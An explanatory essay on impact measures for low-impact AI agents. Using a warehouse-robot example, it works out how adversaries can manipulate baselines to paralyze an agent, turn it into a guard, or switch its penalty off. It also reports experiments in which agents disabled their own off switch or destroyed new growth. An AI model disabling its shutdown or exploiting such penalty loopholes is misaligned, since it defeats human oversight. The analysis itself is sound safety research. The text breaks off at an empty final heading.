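# Manipulating the baseline of an impact measure to paralyze or steer a low-impact agent

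## What does a low-impact agent compare the world with?

A low-impact agent is an artificial agent that is rewarded for doing a task and penalized for changing its surroundings. AI safety researchers proposed such agents because designers can usually describe the job they want done but cannot list all the damage an agent might do in the course of it, so they penalize change in general. Researchers call the rule that computes the penalty an impact measure. It compares the actual world with a reference state called the baseline. The baseline may be the world as it was when someone switched the agent on, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, or the world as it would be if the agent had skipped its latest action.

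People who control part of the agent's surroundings can influence that comparison without altering the agent itself. They can make useful actions look destructive, which may stop the agent from working altogether, or make destructive actions look harmless. Very little published work covers this kind of deliberate manipulation, so anyone studying it has to reason mostly from the published definitions.

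### Side effects and the penalty

The standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. They could add a penalty for that, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and designers who add penalties one at a time will never cover every possible harm. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), a survey of the field, defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones.

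Penalizing all change can make sense even though only some of it is bad. Amodei and colleagues argued that side effects tend to be bad on average, because they disturb a status quo that may already reflect what people want. That assumption is reasonable in an ordinary office, but it looks much weaker once someone with different goals can arrange the status quo.

The formal setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which behaviour pays. At each time step t the world is in some state sₜ, a full description of where the robot, the box and the vase are. The agent chooses an action aₜ, the world moves to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance, and the agent receives a reward r. A rule for choosing actions is a policy. The agent looks for the policy with the highest total reward, counting later rewards at a discount γ between 0 and 1. Krakovna, Orseau and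 colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, also give the agent a do-nothing action, or no-op, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. They then replace the task reward with

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ₊₁ is the actual state after the action and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state. The deviation measure d turns the difference between them into a number, and the scale β sets the penalty per unit of difference.

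The penalty discourages impact but does not forbid it. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette. A robot can walk around a vase in a few extra seconds, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A flat rule against irreversible acts would forbid breaking either the vase or the eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty is large enough that the robot walks around the vase, but small enough that it still makes the omelette.

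Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the penalty in the same way, into a baseline, a deviation measure and a scale. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, replace the scale with a prediction model, since an agent needs a model of the world to predict what its actions will do. The prediction model matters when other people supply the information that goes into it, though it is easy to overlook when it is perfect.

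### The three baselines

The comparison with a world that lacks the agent goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). They wrote the AI's utility as U = u − μR, where u is the task, R the penalty for impact and μ the scale. They put an upper bound on u but none on R, so that no success at the task could offset an unlimited impact. Their baseline was the world in which the AI is never successfully switched on. They gave that world a definite probability by routing the switch-on signal through a wire that crosses an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares its predictions for the case where the signal gets through and the case where it doesn't. They also suggested sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can see whether it is running, because otherwise its existence alone would make the two worlds differ.

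Later researchers mostly replaced the baseline in which the agent is never switched on with one in which it is switched on but does nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that these are slightly different, since an agent's presence can influence the world even when it does nothing. An adversary could make the difference large. For example, a worker may intend to smash a crate only if there is an idle robot in the aisle to blame. The crate then breaks under the second baseline but not the first.

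Three baselines recur in the literature.

The starting-state baseline is s₀, the state when the agent is switched on. Designers first chose it because it requires no prediction and works well where the agent is the only source of change. Amodei and colleagues thought it very naive, because an agent penalized for every departure from s₀ has a reason to interfere, which means preventing changes it did not cause.

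The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. Researchers proposed it so that the agent would not be penalized for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. It can give the agent an incentive for offsetting, which means undoing the effects of its own action to return to the baseline.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. It branches off from the previous state, sₜ₋₁, rather than from the initial state, s₀. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it so that an agent is penalized for each action only once, when it acts, and is not penalized for doing nothing.

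Turner and colleagues also observe that, in choosing a baseline, designers assume something about how the world came to be favourable to their real aims. With a starting-state baseline, they assume that the initial state was set up well; with an inaction baseline, that the processes already running were set up well; and with a stepwise baseline, that other people and processes keep readjusting sensibly to what the agent does. An adversary would target these assumptions by tampering with the initial state, the processes already running, or other people's responses, respectively.

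A baseline in which the agent does nothing can include a disaster even if no adversary has manipulated it. Amodei and colleagues noted that a robot carrying a heavy box does something quite drastic if it suddenly stops. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, which will probably crash if its driver does nothing.

Naiff and Goel call roughly the same three baselines "initial state", "initial inaction" and "future inaction". The choice among them is still open. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers all three and chooses stepwise inaction. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the side-effects literature as a whole in terms of deviation from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action.

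### Measuring the difference

The agent needs a way to quantify its distance from the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world with millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalizing the largest change in the probability of any combination of values. Most of the later experiments use one of three more compact measures, all based on what the agent could still bring about.

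The simplest is unreachability. Define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ that any policy can achieve

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount no greater than 1. If y is ten steps away and γᵣ is 0.99, reachability is about 0.90. If there is no way back at all, it is 0. The penalty is then

unreachability = 1 − R(actual; baseline)

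With γᵣ set to exactly 1, only irreversible changes cost anything.

Unreachability is a flawed measure because it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues tested this on a small grid in which the agent must push a box aside to reach its goal. The short path leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it where someone can still move it. Agents with the unreachability penalty took the short path under every baseline.

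Relative reachability repairs this by looking at all the states the agent might want to reach, instead of the baseline state alone:

relative reachability = the average, over all states s, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

Suppose a robot can break three crates but not mend them, γᵣ is 1, and everything else is ignored. With all the crates intact, the robot can reach all eight possible states. After one breakage it can reach only four, so the relative reachability penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. The penalty rises to 0.75 after two breakages and 0.875 after three. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in each case.

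The same count matters for manipulation because damage that somebody else does to the surroundings can lower the penalty for further damage, including damage to things nobody has touched yet. This is a deduction from the formula, not a published finding. Suppose two of the three crates are already broken in both the baseline and the actual world, and the robot breaks the last one. The baseline leaves two states within reach and the actual world leaves one, so the penalty is 1/8, or 0.125. If the other two crates had been whole, the penalty would have been 0.5.

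Attainable utility, the measure of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designers pick a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task. For each of them the agent works out V(s), the most it could collect from state s if it pursued that goal. The penalty is

attainable utility penalty = the average, over all the auxiliary goals, of |V(baseline) − V(actual)|

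The idea is that breaking expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have specified. The method works surprisingly well with goals drawn at random. In one of the grid worlds, five random reward functions were enough to keep the agent from causing the side effect. Under certain conditions, relative reachability is the special case of this method with one goal per state.

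The two formulas also differ in whether they count gains. Relative reachability, as written above, uses a truncated difference, max(difference, 0), and counts only losses. Attainable utility uses the absolute difference, so it counts gains too. Penalizing gains can discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. If people are about to switch the agent off and it hides, it can achieve far more than in the baseline, where it is off, and a truncated measure does not penalize that gain. Krakovna and colleagues tried both versions with the inaction baseline, in a grid where the agent can disable its own off switch. With either measure, the agent disabled the switch when the difference was truncated and left it alone when the difference was absolute. However, an absolute measure also discourages improvements people would welcome.

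### Delayed effects and the scale

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact when that action is compared with the baseline. A few steps later the vase falls and breaks, but by then the robot's latest action is a different one, and the baseline for that action already includes the vase breaking.

Turner and colleagues work through a similar case with an off switch. The switch ends the run unless the agent disables it within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. With the discount of 0.996 that they use in their experiments, disabling the switch at once has a value of 250 under that goal. Doing nothing has a value of 249, since the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The agent therefore gets a penalty of 1 for avoiding shutdown, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have given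 a penalty of 250.

The proposed remedy is the inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The agent runs one rollout for the acting branch, where it takes its action and then does nothing, and another for the baseline branch, where it does nothing throughout. The vase breaks only on the acting branch, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt.

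Turner and colleagues compare the two branches at a single later moment, so a difference that shows up after that moment escapes. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later moment, with less weight on the distant ones:

rollout value of a state = (1 − γ) × the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2, …, of γᵏ × V(the state after k idle steps)

Under this rule, a permanent difference that begins k steps from now has a weight of γᵏ. With a discount factor of 0.99, a difference that begins a hundred steps from now still has a weight of about 0.37. An adversary who wants an event to count, or not to count, therefore has to time it according to which version the designers chose.

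Lindner and colleagues object that the acting branch is a strange prediction, because in it the agent takes one action and then does nothing. A robot that jumps, for example, cannot plan its landing in this branch. The impact measure therefore penalizes the agent for the effect of starting something and abandoning it, which may be far worse than the effect of finishing it.

The remaining choice is the scale of the penalty, which Turner and colleagues suggest loosely interpreting as the designers' belief about how badly they may have specified the task. In practice, people tune it. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept whichever performed best in each grid. Tuning is more worrying with a powerful system. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. Nobody knows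 how wide the useful range is, so the designers might take a million small steps while the AI does nothing, then skip past safe behaviour into dangerous behaviour on the next step. Designers also tune the scale without an adversary present and then leave it fixed, which lets an adversary plan around it.

In one important version, the penalty for the same loss varies with the baseline. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total value the agent could attain across all its auxiliary goals after doing nothing, so that the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards drops out. The baseline therefore enters the formula twice, in the difference and in the divisor. Suppose the agent could attain 10 in total after doing nothing, and an action would reduce this to 8. The penalty is 2/10, or 0.2. If somebody locks away tools and rooms so that both figures drop by 6, the difference is still 2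 but the divisor is 4, so the penalty rises to 0.5 even though the action does no more harm than before. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a related worry about an impact penalty that someone once wrote on a whiteboard as a fraction. Its denominator could come very close to zero, and an agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties.

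### A warehouse and an adversary

To see how manipulation works, suppose a robot makes deliveries in a warehouse that stores other people's crates. Its reward is 10 for a delivery by the short route, 9 for one by the long route and 0 for staying idle. It receives a penalty of 3 for each crate that is broken on the acting branch but intact on the baseline branch. In the penalty formula, the deviation measure is the number of such crates, in the truncated form, and β is 3. The robot treats a delivery as one decision and is penalized once, except where an example needs several time steps.

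Suppose one crate sticks out into the short aisle and the robot cannot pass without crushing it. The short route is now worth 10 − 3 = 7 and the long route is worth 9, so the robot takes the long route and the owner keeps the crate, as the penalty's inventors intended. If the long route had been worth only 6, the robot would have crushed the crate.

The three baselines lead to different penalties when something other than the robot changes the world. Suppose a forklift driver accidentally drops a crate shortly after the robot is switched on. With the starting-state baseline, the robot is penalized 3 whatever it does, because the crate was intact at the start, so even standing idle is worth −3. With either inaction baseline, the crate breaks on both branches and the robot gets no penalty. The two inaction baselines differ if the robot itself broke a crate an hour ago. With the inaction baseline,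 that crate still counts against the robot at every later step. With the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized only at the step when it breaks the crate.

The adversary has access to the warehouse but not to the robot's software, so they cannot change the task reward, the impact penalty of 3, the choice of baseline or any other part of the code. They may control four aspects of the world around the robot.

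The state when the agent is switched on consists of where the crates stand and which of them are whole. This state completely determines the starting-state baseline, and the inaction baseline also starts from it.

An adversary can also manipulate what happens if the robot stays idle. For example, they could set a timer to release a shelf, or tell a colleague to act at noon unless the robot has left its dock. Both inaction baselines and every rollout depend on this.

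The adversary may also control how the world reacts when the robot acts. For example, there could be a tripwire across an aisle, or a person who has promised to smash something as soon as the robot moves. Either would change the outcome of acting, whichever baseline the designers picked.

Finally, the penalty depends on what the robot believes. Armstrong and Levinstein list this among the known issues with their proposal. The AI calculates the penalty, R, from its own probability estimates, so anything that alters the estimates alters R. They were concerned about an AI that modifies itself, but an outsider could also alter the estimates with a forged work schedule or a doctored camera feed. These could make the robot expect a broken crate without anyone breaking one.

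We can learn little about false beliefs from the classic experiments. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what inaction leads to, and the planning agents of Turner and colleagues had perfect models too. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds an attainable utility penalty for an agent that cannot see the full state of the world. The penalty compares what the agent expects of each auxiliary goal under its present beliefs with what it expects after acting. The do-nothing action exists only inside the calculation and by definition leaves the world unchanged. An adversary therefore seems to gain nothing by threatening to act if the agent stays idle, since nothing ever happens on the baseline side of the calculation, but the agent's beliefs still enter on both sides.

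The robot's penalty depends on the difference between the actual world and the baseline, so someone can manipulate the penalty by changing either one. The table, deduced from the penalty formula, lists ways to do this under the warehouse rule.

| Lever | Effect on the penalty | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Worsen the acting branch | Raises it | A rigged shelf drops a crate if the robot drives past |
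| Improve the baseline branch | Raises it | Someone will rescue a doomed crate, but only if the robot stays idle |
| Worsen the baseline branch | Lowers it | Someone will smash a crate if the robot stays idle, so the robot can crush it for nothing |

An adversary could also lower the penalty by improving the acting branch, for example by moving a crate out of the robot's way. This can steer the robot towards one aisle or another, but it is hard to call it an attack because it works by sparing the crate.

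The bottom row of the table depends on the truncated count. An absolute difference would also penalize the robot for crates that are whole on the acting branch and broken on the baseline branch. Smashing a crate on the baseline branch would then lower the penalty for crushing that crate and raise the penalty for leaving it alone. An adversary who wants to exploit this has to know which of the two rules the robot follows.

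None of this has had much attention. A leading survey of the subject, by Saisubramanian and colleagues, expressly excludes side effects that result from "intentional adversarial attack on the system". That makes sense for a survey about incomplete knowledge, but it puts the present problem outside the field's boundary. Arbital describes a case, first noticed by Stuart Armstrong, in which a second party unintentionally makes the penalty ineffective. Two AIs share a task, and each will take over all of it if the other fails. Each can then reason that its own inaction would change almost nothing and count its impact as close to zero, even though together they change a great deal.

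The closest thing to a direct statement of the problem comes from insurance. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging an AI agent a toll for each action with outside consequences. The toll is the risk of loss if the agent acts minus the risk of loss if it takes a safe default instead, with negative values counted as zero. The default for sending an email is to save a draft, and the default for making a trade is to make it on paper only. Chen requires the contract to fix these defaults in advance, because an operator who could choose the default after seeing the toll would choose whichever one made it smallest. This rule stops the agent's own operator from manipulating the choice of default action, but a contract that makes waiting in the dock a robot's default still cannot specify what everyone else in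 the warehouse will do while it waits.

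## How can a starting-state baseline turn the agent into someone else's guard?

An impact measure with a starting-state baseline penalizes a robot for crates that other people break. It also penalizes the robot for their ordinary work, because at noon it still compares the warehouse with how it stood when somebody switched the robot on at eight.

A penalty the robot cannot avoid does not change its choice, because it lowers the value of every option equally. Suppose five crates will fall and break this morning whatever the robot does. Under the warehouse rule, a delivery is then worth 10 − 15 = −5 and standing idle is worth −15, so the robot still delivers. But if the robot could prevent the change, it can escape the penalty by stopping whoever is about to cause it. Several groups of researchers have produced this behavior, called interference, in small simulated worlds.

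### Sushi and a toy train

In work from 2018 and 2019, Krakovna and colleagues designed a test for interference set in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions and carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it needs the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or takes it off the belt on the way. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state with that sushi in it, and an impact measure with a starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for that loss.

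Scores ran from 0 for taking the dish to 1 for the desired behaviour. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0. With either inaction baseline they scored close to 1, because the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so adding a penalty with the starting-state baseline made behaviour worse. The researchers had tuned the penalty scale for each agent, so poor tuning does not explain the zeros. The two paths are equally long, though, so the agent gives up nothing by interfering, and even a tiny penalty can determine which path it takes. The test therefore shows which behaviour the penalty favours, but very little about how strongly.

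In the follow-up paper *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) rewarded agents for keeping possible later tasks achievable. This gives nearly the same incentive as penalizing them for losing options they had at the start. Those agents took the sushi about once per episode. When the researchers stopped counting tasks that would have become impossible anyway, the agents left it alone. A less exact version, built on a neural network, interfered 0.64 times per episode without that correction and 0.05 times with it. The paper also formally defines an interference incentive, which exists whenever an agent with no task would still gain by departing from its default behaviour.

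Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) reported a more destructive result in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, using a toy train that runs around a track. One of their comparison agents was penalized for any departure from the features of the starting state, including the train's position. It immediately stepped on the train and broke it to keep it from moving. A broken train was also a departure from the starting state, but evidently it drew a smaller penalty than a moving one.

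### Destroying whatever is new

Those worlds are tiny. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a larger one based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns or removing unwanted red ones. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. The agent received a fixed penalty for each cell that left its starting condition, and restoring the cell cancelled the penalty.

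The results below are from the removal task with spawners. For disturbance of the yellow patterns, a score of about 0.1 is random noise.

| Penalty per changed cell | Share of task done | Steps taken | Disturbance of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.11 |

At a penalty of 0.5, the agent still did most of its job, but it stayed until almost the end of the episode and destroyed the yellow patterns. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that it was removing new growth to bring the board back towards its starting state, and that such an agent would rather destroy the spawners themselves than let them create anything. At a penalty of 1.5, the yellow patterns survived because the agent had almost stopped working. The effect was much weaker on the building task, where the disturbance stayed at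 the noise level until the highest penalty, where it reached only 0.27. Perhaps agents trained to remove cells were more likely to remove the yellow ones too.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested a similar penalty in the same world. On levels without spawners, it prevented side effects well, sometimes better than attainable utility did. On the level with spawners, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. On that level, an attainable utility agent with a stepwise baseline earned 111% of an unpenalized agent's reward, with 39% of the side effects.

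These failures also qualify the point about unavoidable penalties. An agent that already understands its world can ignore a penalty it cannot avoid, but one that is still learning sees a large and seemingly random penalty. Wainwright and Eckersley found that this drowned out the signal from the task. Somebody who only makes a mess during training might therefore do lasting damage.

### Posting the guard

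Unlike a spawner, a person could deliberately choose which changes the robot has an incentive to prevent. The attacks described below follow from the published definitions, but none of the experiments above included an adversary.

Suppose an adversary rigs a shelf so that five crates will fall unless the robot spends its time holding them up. All five were whole when the robot was switched on. If it leaves to make a delivery by the short route, which is clear today, it scores 10 for the delivery minus a penalty of 15 for the broken crates, or −5. If it stays and holds the crates up, it scores 0, so it guards the shelf.

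| Crates at risk | Deliver | Guard | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 0 | Delivers |
| 4 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 0 | Guards |
| 5 | 10 − 15 = −5 | 0 | Guards |

In general, the adversary needs more crates than the task reward divided by the penalty per crate. Here that ratio is 10/3, so four crates are enough, and doubling the reward for a delivery raises the number only to seven. The crates can be empty, since the penalty depends on the number of crates and not their contents, and none of them breaks if the attack works. The adversary also decides where the robot will stand, which could help someone who wants it away from a particular door.

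This attack fails under either inaction baseline. An idle robot would not have held the shelf, so the crates fall in the baseline too, and the delivery is worth its full 10.

The warehouse rule may overstate how many crates the attack requires, because it penalizes the robot only once for each crate. The formula that Krakovna and colleagues use penalizes the agent at every time step for as long as the difference lasts. If the robot makes one delivery every ten steps, it earns an average of 1 per step, but it loses 3 per step for a single broken crate until somebody mends it. One crate is then enough to keep the robot at the shelf indefinitely.

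### Switching the penalty off

An adversary can also use the same baseline to make the robot careless, by making one change that the robot cannot undo. Unreachability is at its maximum of 1 whenever the robot cannot get back to the starting state.

Suppose the warehouse has three crates, one of which blocks the short aisle, and the robot can break crates but not mend them. Before the robot chooses its route, an outsider might smash one of the other two. The scale β is 3, and reversible changes carry no penalty.

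| Deviation measure | Broken by outsider | Short route, crushing the crate | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 0 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 9 | Long |
| Unreachability | 1 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 9 − 3 = 6 | Short |
| Relative reachability | 0 | 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 | 9 | Long |
| Relative reachability | 1 | 10 − 2.25 = 7.75 | 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 | Short |
| Number of broken crates | 0 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 9 | Long |
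| Number of broken crates | 1 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 9 − 3 = 6 | Long |

With unreachability, the outsider's one broken crate removes the penalty completely, so the robot could go on to crush everything in the building. The relative reachability penalty only weakens with each breakage, but at this scale one broken crate is already enough. With a β of 5, the outsider would have to break two. Counting broken crates is immune to this attack, but it is also the rule that let the adversary station the robot at the shelf. Unreachability resists the shelf attack because, at a β of 3, its penalty can never exceed 3, so the robot would leave five crates to fall and make its delivery for 7.

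The sushi experiment is direct evidence of this saturation. Agents with the unreachability measure and the starting-state baseline left the dish alone, as intended, but Krakovna and colleagues explain that they behaved as if they had no penalty. The starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always 1.

The 2020 follow-up shows how such an agent treats its surroundings once it can no longer restore the starting state. In two of its puzzles the agent collects coins, which vanish, so the starting state is lost after the first one. Agents rewarded for reversibility then pushed boxes where they could not retrieve them, two in one puzzle and three in the other, the same numbers as agents with no safety reward. Here the task itself saturated the penalty, but damage by an outsider has the same effect on the formula. Turner and colleagues remark that agents often cannot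 keep the initial state reachable. In a busy warehouse, the penalty would probably saturate within hours even without sabotage.

### Who picks the moment?

The discussion so far has taken the starting state as given. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an early set of test environments, suggested that the baseline be a past state that somebody considers desirable, such as the starting state. It left open who makes that judgement, and in practice that may be whoever switches the agent on.

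A real robot restarts when its battery runs out or its software updates. If every restart records a new starting state, anyone who can cut the power can choose the baseline. They could smash some shelves, then unplug the robot and plug it back in. The new baseline would include the broken shelves, so the robot could drive over what was left of them without penalty. This is the simplest form of penalty laundering. Keeping the original baseline through every restart would prevent it, but after a few months the robot would be penalized for every change since its installation.

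An adversary can also get the robot to preserve an arrangement. Suppose somebody wedges a fire door open at seven, a colleague switches the robot on at eight, and the caretaker closes the door at nine. If the penalty includes reversible changes, as it does with a discounted reachability measure, the robot has a reason to open the door again. It would keep reopening the door after the caretaker closed it, as long as the penalty for leaving it closed outweighed the reward it lost by making the trip.

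Researchers who design impact penalties have mostly abandoned the starting-state baseline, for reasons unrelated to adversaries. Naiff and Goel rejected it because it encourages stagnation, which they considered undesirable in the real world. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* rejects it because an agent might be penalized for changes it did not cause. Researchers who study how robots learn preferences have kept much more of the idea behind it, that the starting state reflects what people want.

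### Reading people's wishes from the room

Shah and colleagues argued that by the time a robot arrives somewhere, the people there have already arranged things to suit themselves. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, they have presumably been walking around it. The robot can work out from this what they care about and protect that instead of everything.

Their method imagines a person, Alice, who acted in the room for T steps before the robot's arrival and usually chose sensibly. For each set of preferences θ that Alice might have had, it computes

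p(s₀ | θ) = the sum, over every past that ends in s₀, of the probability of that past if Alice's preferences were θ

and adopts the θ that makes the observed state most likely. The robot then acts on a mixture of those preferences and its assigned task.

Krakovna and colleagues expected this method to cause interference too, since it also starts from the initial state. But in the toy train world, the robot left the train running. It knew that the train moves by itself, so it could infer nothing about Alice from the train's position. The prediction looks too pessimistic for a robot that knows how its world works, but Shah and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a robot has this knowledge.

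An adversary can exploit this method because it attributes whatever the robot finds to Alice. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a robot that can reach its goal over a paved path or a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, the robot infers that people have avoided walking on it, so it should avoid it too. An adversary could therefore keep the robot off that route by laying a new carpet the night before.

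Staging is more effective when the robot assumes a longer history. As a rough illustration, suppose that people who did not care about a vase would break it on half of all days. If the robot assumes ten days of history, an intact vase is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely if people are careful with it as if they are not. The robot treats a vase that somebody put there an hour ago as if it had survived all ten days. Shah and colleagues found that when they overstated the length of the history, T, the robot still drew correct conclusions about what to leave alone. That is reassuring when nobody has staged the room, but in a staged room it means that assuming too long a history will not weaken the false conclusion.

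Someone could also stage a room to give the robot work to do. In one test, a robot with no task saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees, concluded that Alice wanted apples in the basket, and began picking more. The researchers doubted whether this was desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it had inferred instead of the one Alice set.

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extended the method to simulated bodies with realistic physics. From a single snapshot of a cheetah-like robot balancing on its front leg, their system learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. Their model assumes that one person produced the observed state. They noted that in any realistic setting many people shape it at once, and thought that handling this would probably need new algorithms. Until a robot can separate one person's effects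 on the state from another's, it cannot discount an intruder's.

Household robotics researchers have since applied the idea. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 people arrange groceries, toiletries and other household items, and made 110,000 test cases from the results. The robot has to put new items where a person would want them, based on how that person arranged things before and what is already on the shelves. Systems that used both sources did better than systems that used one. Using both probably also offers some protection against tampering, since a visitor who rearranges the pantry changes only what is on the shelves today, but Ramachandruni and Chernova did not test this.

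In the newest of these systems, described in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), a robot's movement is replayed while a person deliberately moves objects around until the movement becomes acceptable. Because the robot's path stays the same, the object that moved must be what made the difference. In one test, a cup stood next to a laptop that the robot was supposed to avoid. None of the learning systems could tell which object mattered when the teacher corrected only the robot's arm, but one could when the teacher moved the laptop instead. Ngui and colleagues generated all the corrections themselves and have yet to try the method with ordinary users. An intruder would have less time to act here than in a room left open all night, but the robot still treats whoever moves the laptop as its teacher.

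## How can staged harm make doing nothing the agent's best choice?

The two inaction baselines stop the shelf attack, but they don't protect against damage that happens only if the robot acts. An adversary who arranges such damage can make the penalty for every useful action larger than its reward. The robot then does best by staying in its dock, which is called paralysis.

The stepwise baseline never penalizes doing nothing, so in the warehouse doing nothing is always worth 0. To make it the agent's best choice, an adversary only has to bring the value of every other option below 0.

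The attacks in this section are again deductions from the published formulas, not experimental results.

### A gate wired to a shelf

Suppose both aisles lie behind a single gate, and somebody has run a wire from the gate to a high shelf. Opening the gate brings down k crates, which stay whole if the robot remains in its dock. A delivery by the short route is now worth

10 − 3k

With three crates on the shelf, the delivery is worth 1, so the robot goes ahead, but with four it is worth −2, so the robot stays put. The long route is even worse because it is worth only 9 before the penalty.

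As with the shelf, staged damage paralyzes the agent only if it exceeds the task reward divided by β. If the deviation measure has a maximum, the damage may be unable to exceed that threshold. Relative reachability, for example, never exceeds 1, so the designers would have to set β above 10 before this kind of trap could stop a delivery worth 10.

The adversary needs little more than a length of wire. If the attack succeeds, the gate stays shut and the crates stay on the shelf, so the adversary can use the same four crates again the next day, and nobody has any damage to investigate. Going back to the starting-state baseline would not help, since the crates were whole when the robot was switched on.

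A robot that plans beyond one delivery is harder to stop, because this trap can go off only once. Suppose the robot makes a delivery every ten steps and discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. All its future deliveries are worth about 100. With the stepwise baseline, it is penalized for the fallen crates only once, so the adversary needs about 34 crates, or a trap that resets itself, to make doing nothing the better choice. The inaction baseline is much more vulnerable if the penalty recurs at every step, because the penalty for a single broken crate then exceeds the robot's reward, as it did at the shelf.

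An adversary can also exploit the inaction rollout, in which the robot takes one action and then stops. Suppose that once the gate is open, a counterweight will crush five crates unless the robot latches the gate on the next step. The robot would open the gate, latch it and drive through, and nothing would break. But in the rollout the robot stops after opening the gate, so the counterweight falls and the penalty is 15. Latching the gate afterwards doesn't remove this penalty. If the measure uses an absolute difference, latching adds another 15, because the five crates are intact when the robot latches the gate but crushed in the baseline, where it does nothing.

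Lindner and colleagues discuss a version of this in which nobody stages the harm. An agent on its way to the shops opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent gets the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018), an early account of attainable utility preservation, gives some experimental evidence of the same hesitation. In one of its grid worlds, an agent has to cross a dog's path without running the dog over. The agent held back until near the end of its plan, when it no longer faced a penalty for stopping in the dog's way. Turner counts this as a merit, since a plan that becomes dangerous if somebody switches the agent off halfway is riskier than one that does not. This is a good argument for the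 rollout, but the rollout also lets an adversary deter the agent with an accident that would never happen if the agent finished what it started.

### A promise to repair

The adversary can get the same result by improving the baseline branch. Suppose five crates are already broken when the robot starts work, and a carpenter will mend them this afternoon only if the robot stays in its dock. The crates end the day whole on the baseline branch but broken on the acting branch. The delivery is therefore worth 10 − 15 = −5, although the robot has not damaged anything.

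This attack works only if the agent looks far enough ahead to predict the repairs. It fails against the starting-state baseline, because the crates were already broken at the start and the robot gets no penalty for leaving them broken.

The promise also costs the adversary more than the gate trap, which requires nothing further from them when it works. If the promise works, the adversary has to pay the carpenter or break their word. Once the crates are repaired, they would have to break more to repeat the attack.

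The penalty of 15 reflects a real loss, since the owner would have five more usable crates if the robot stayed idle. But designers introduced impact measures to stop agents from breaking things, and the formula penalizes a forgone repair as if it were a breakage. Anyone who can offer the owner something worth more than the task can therefore stop the robot by making the offer conditional on the robot staying idle.

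### Shrinking the divisor

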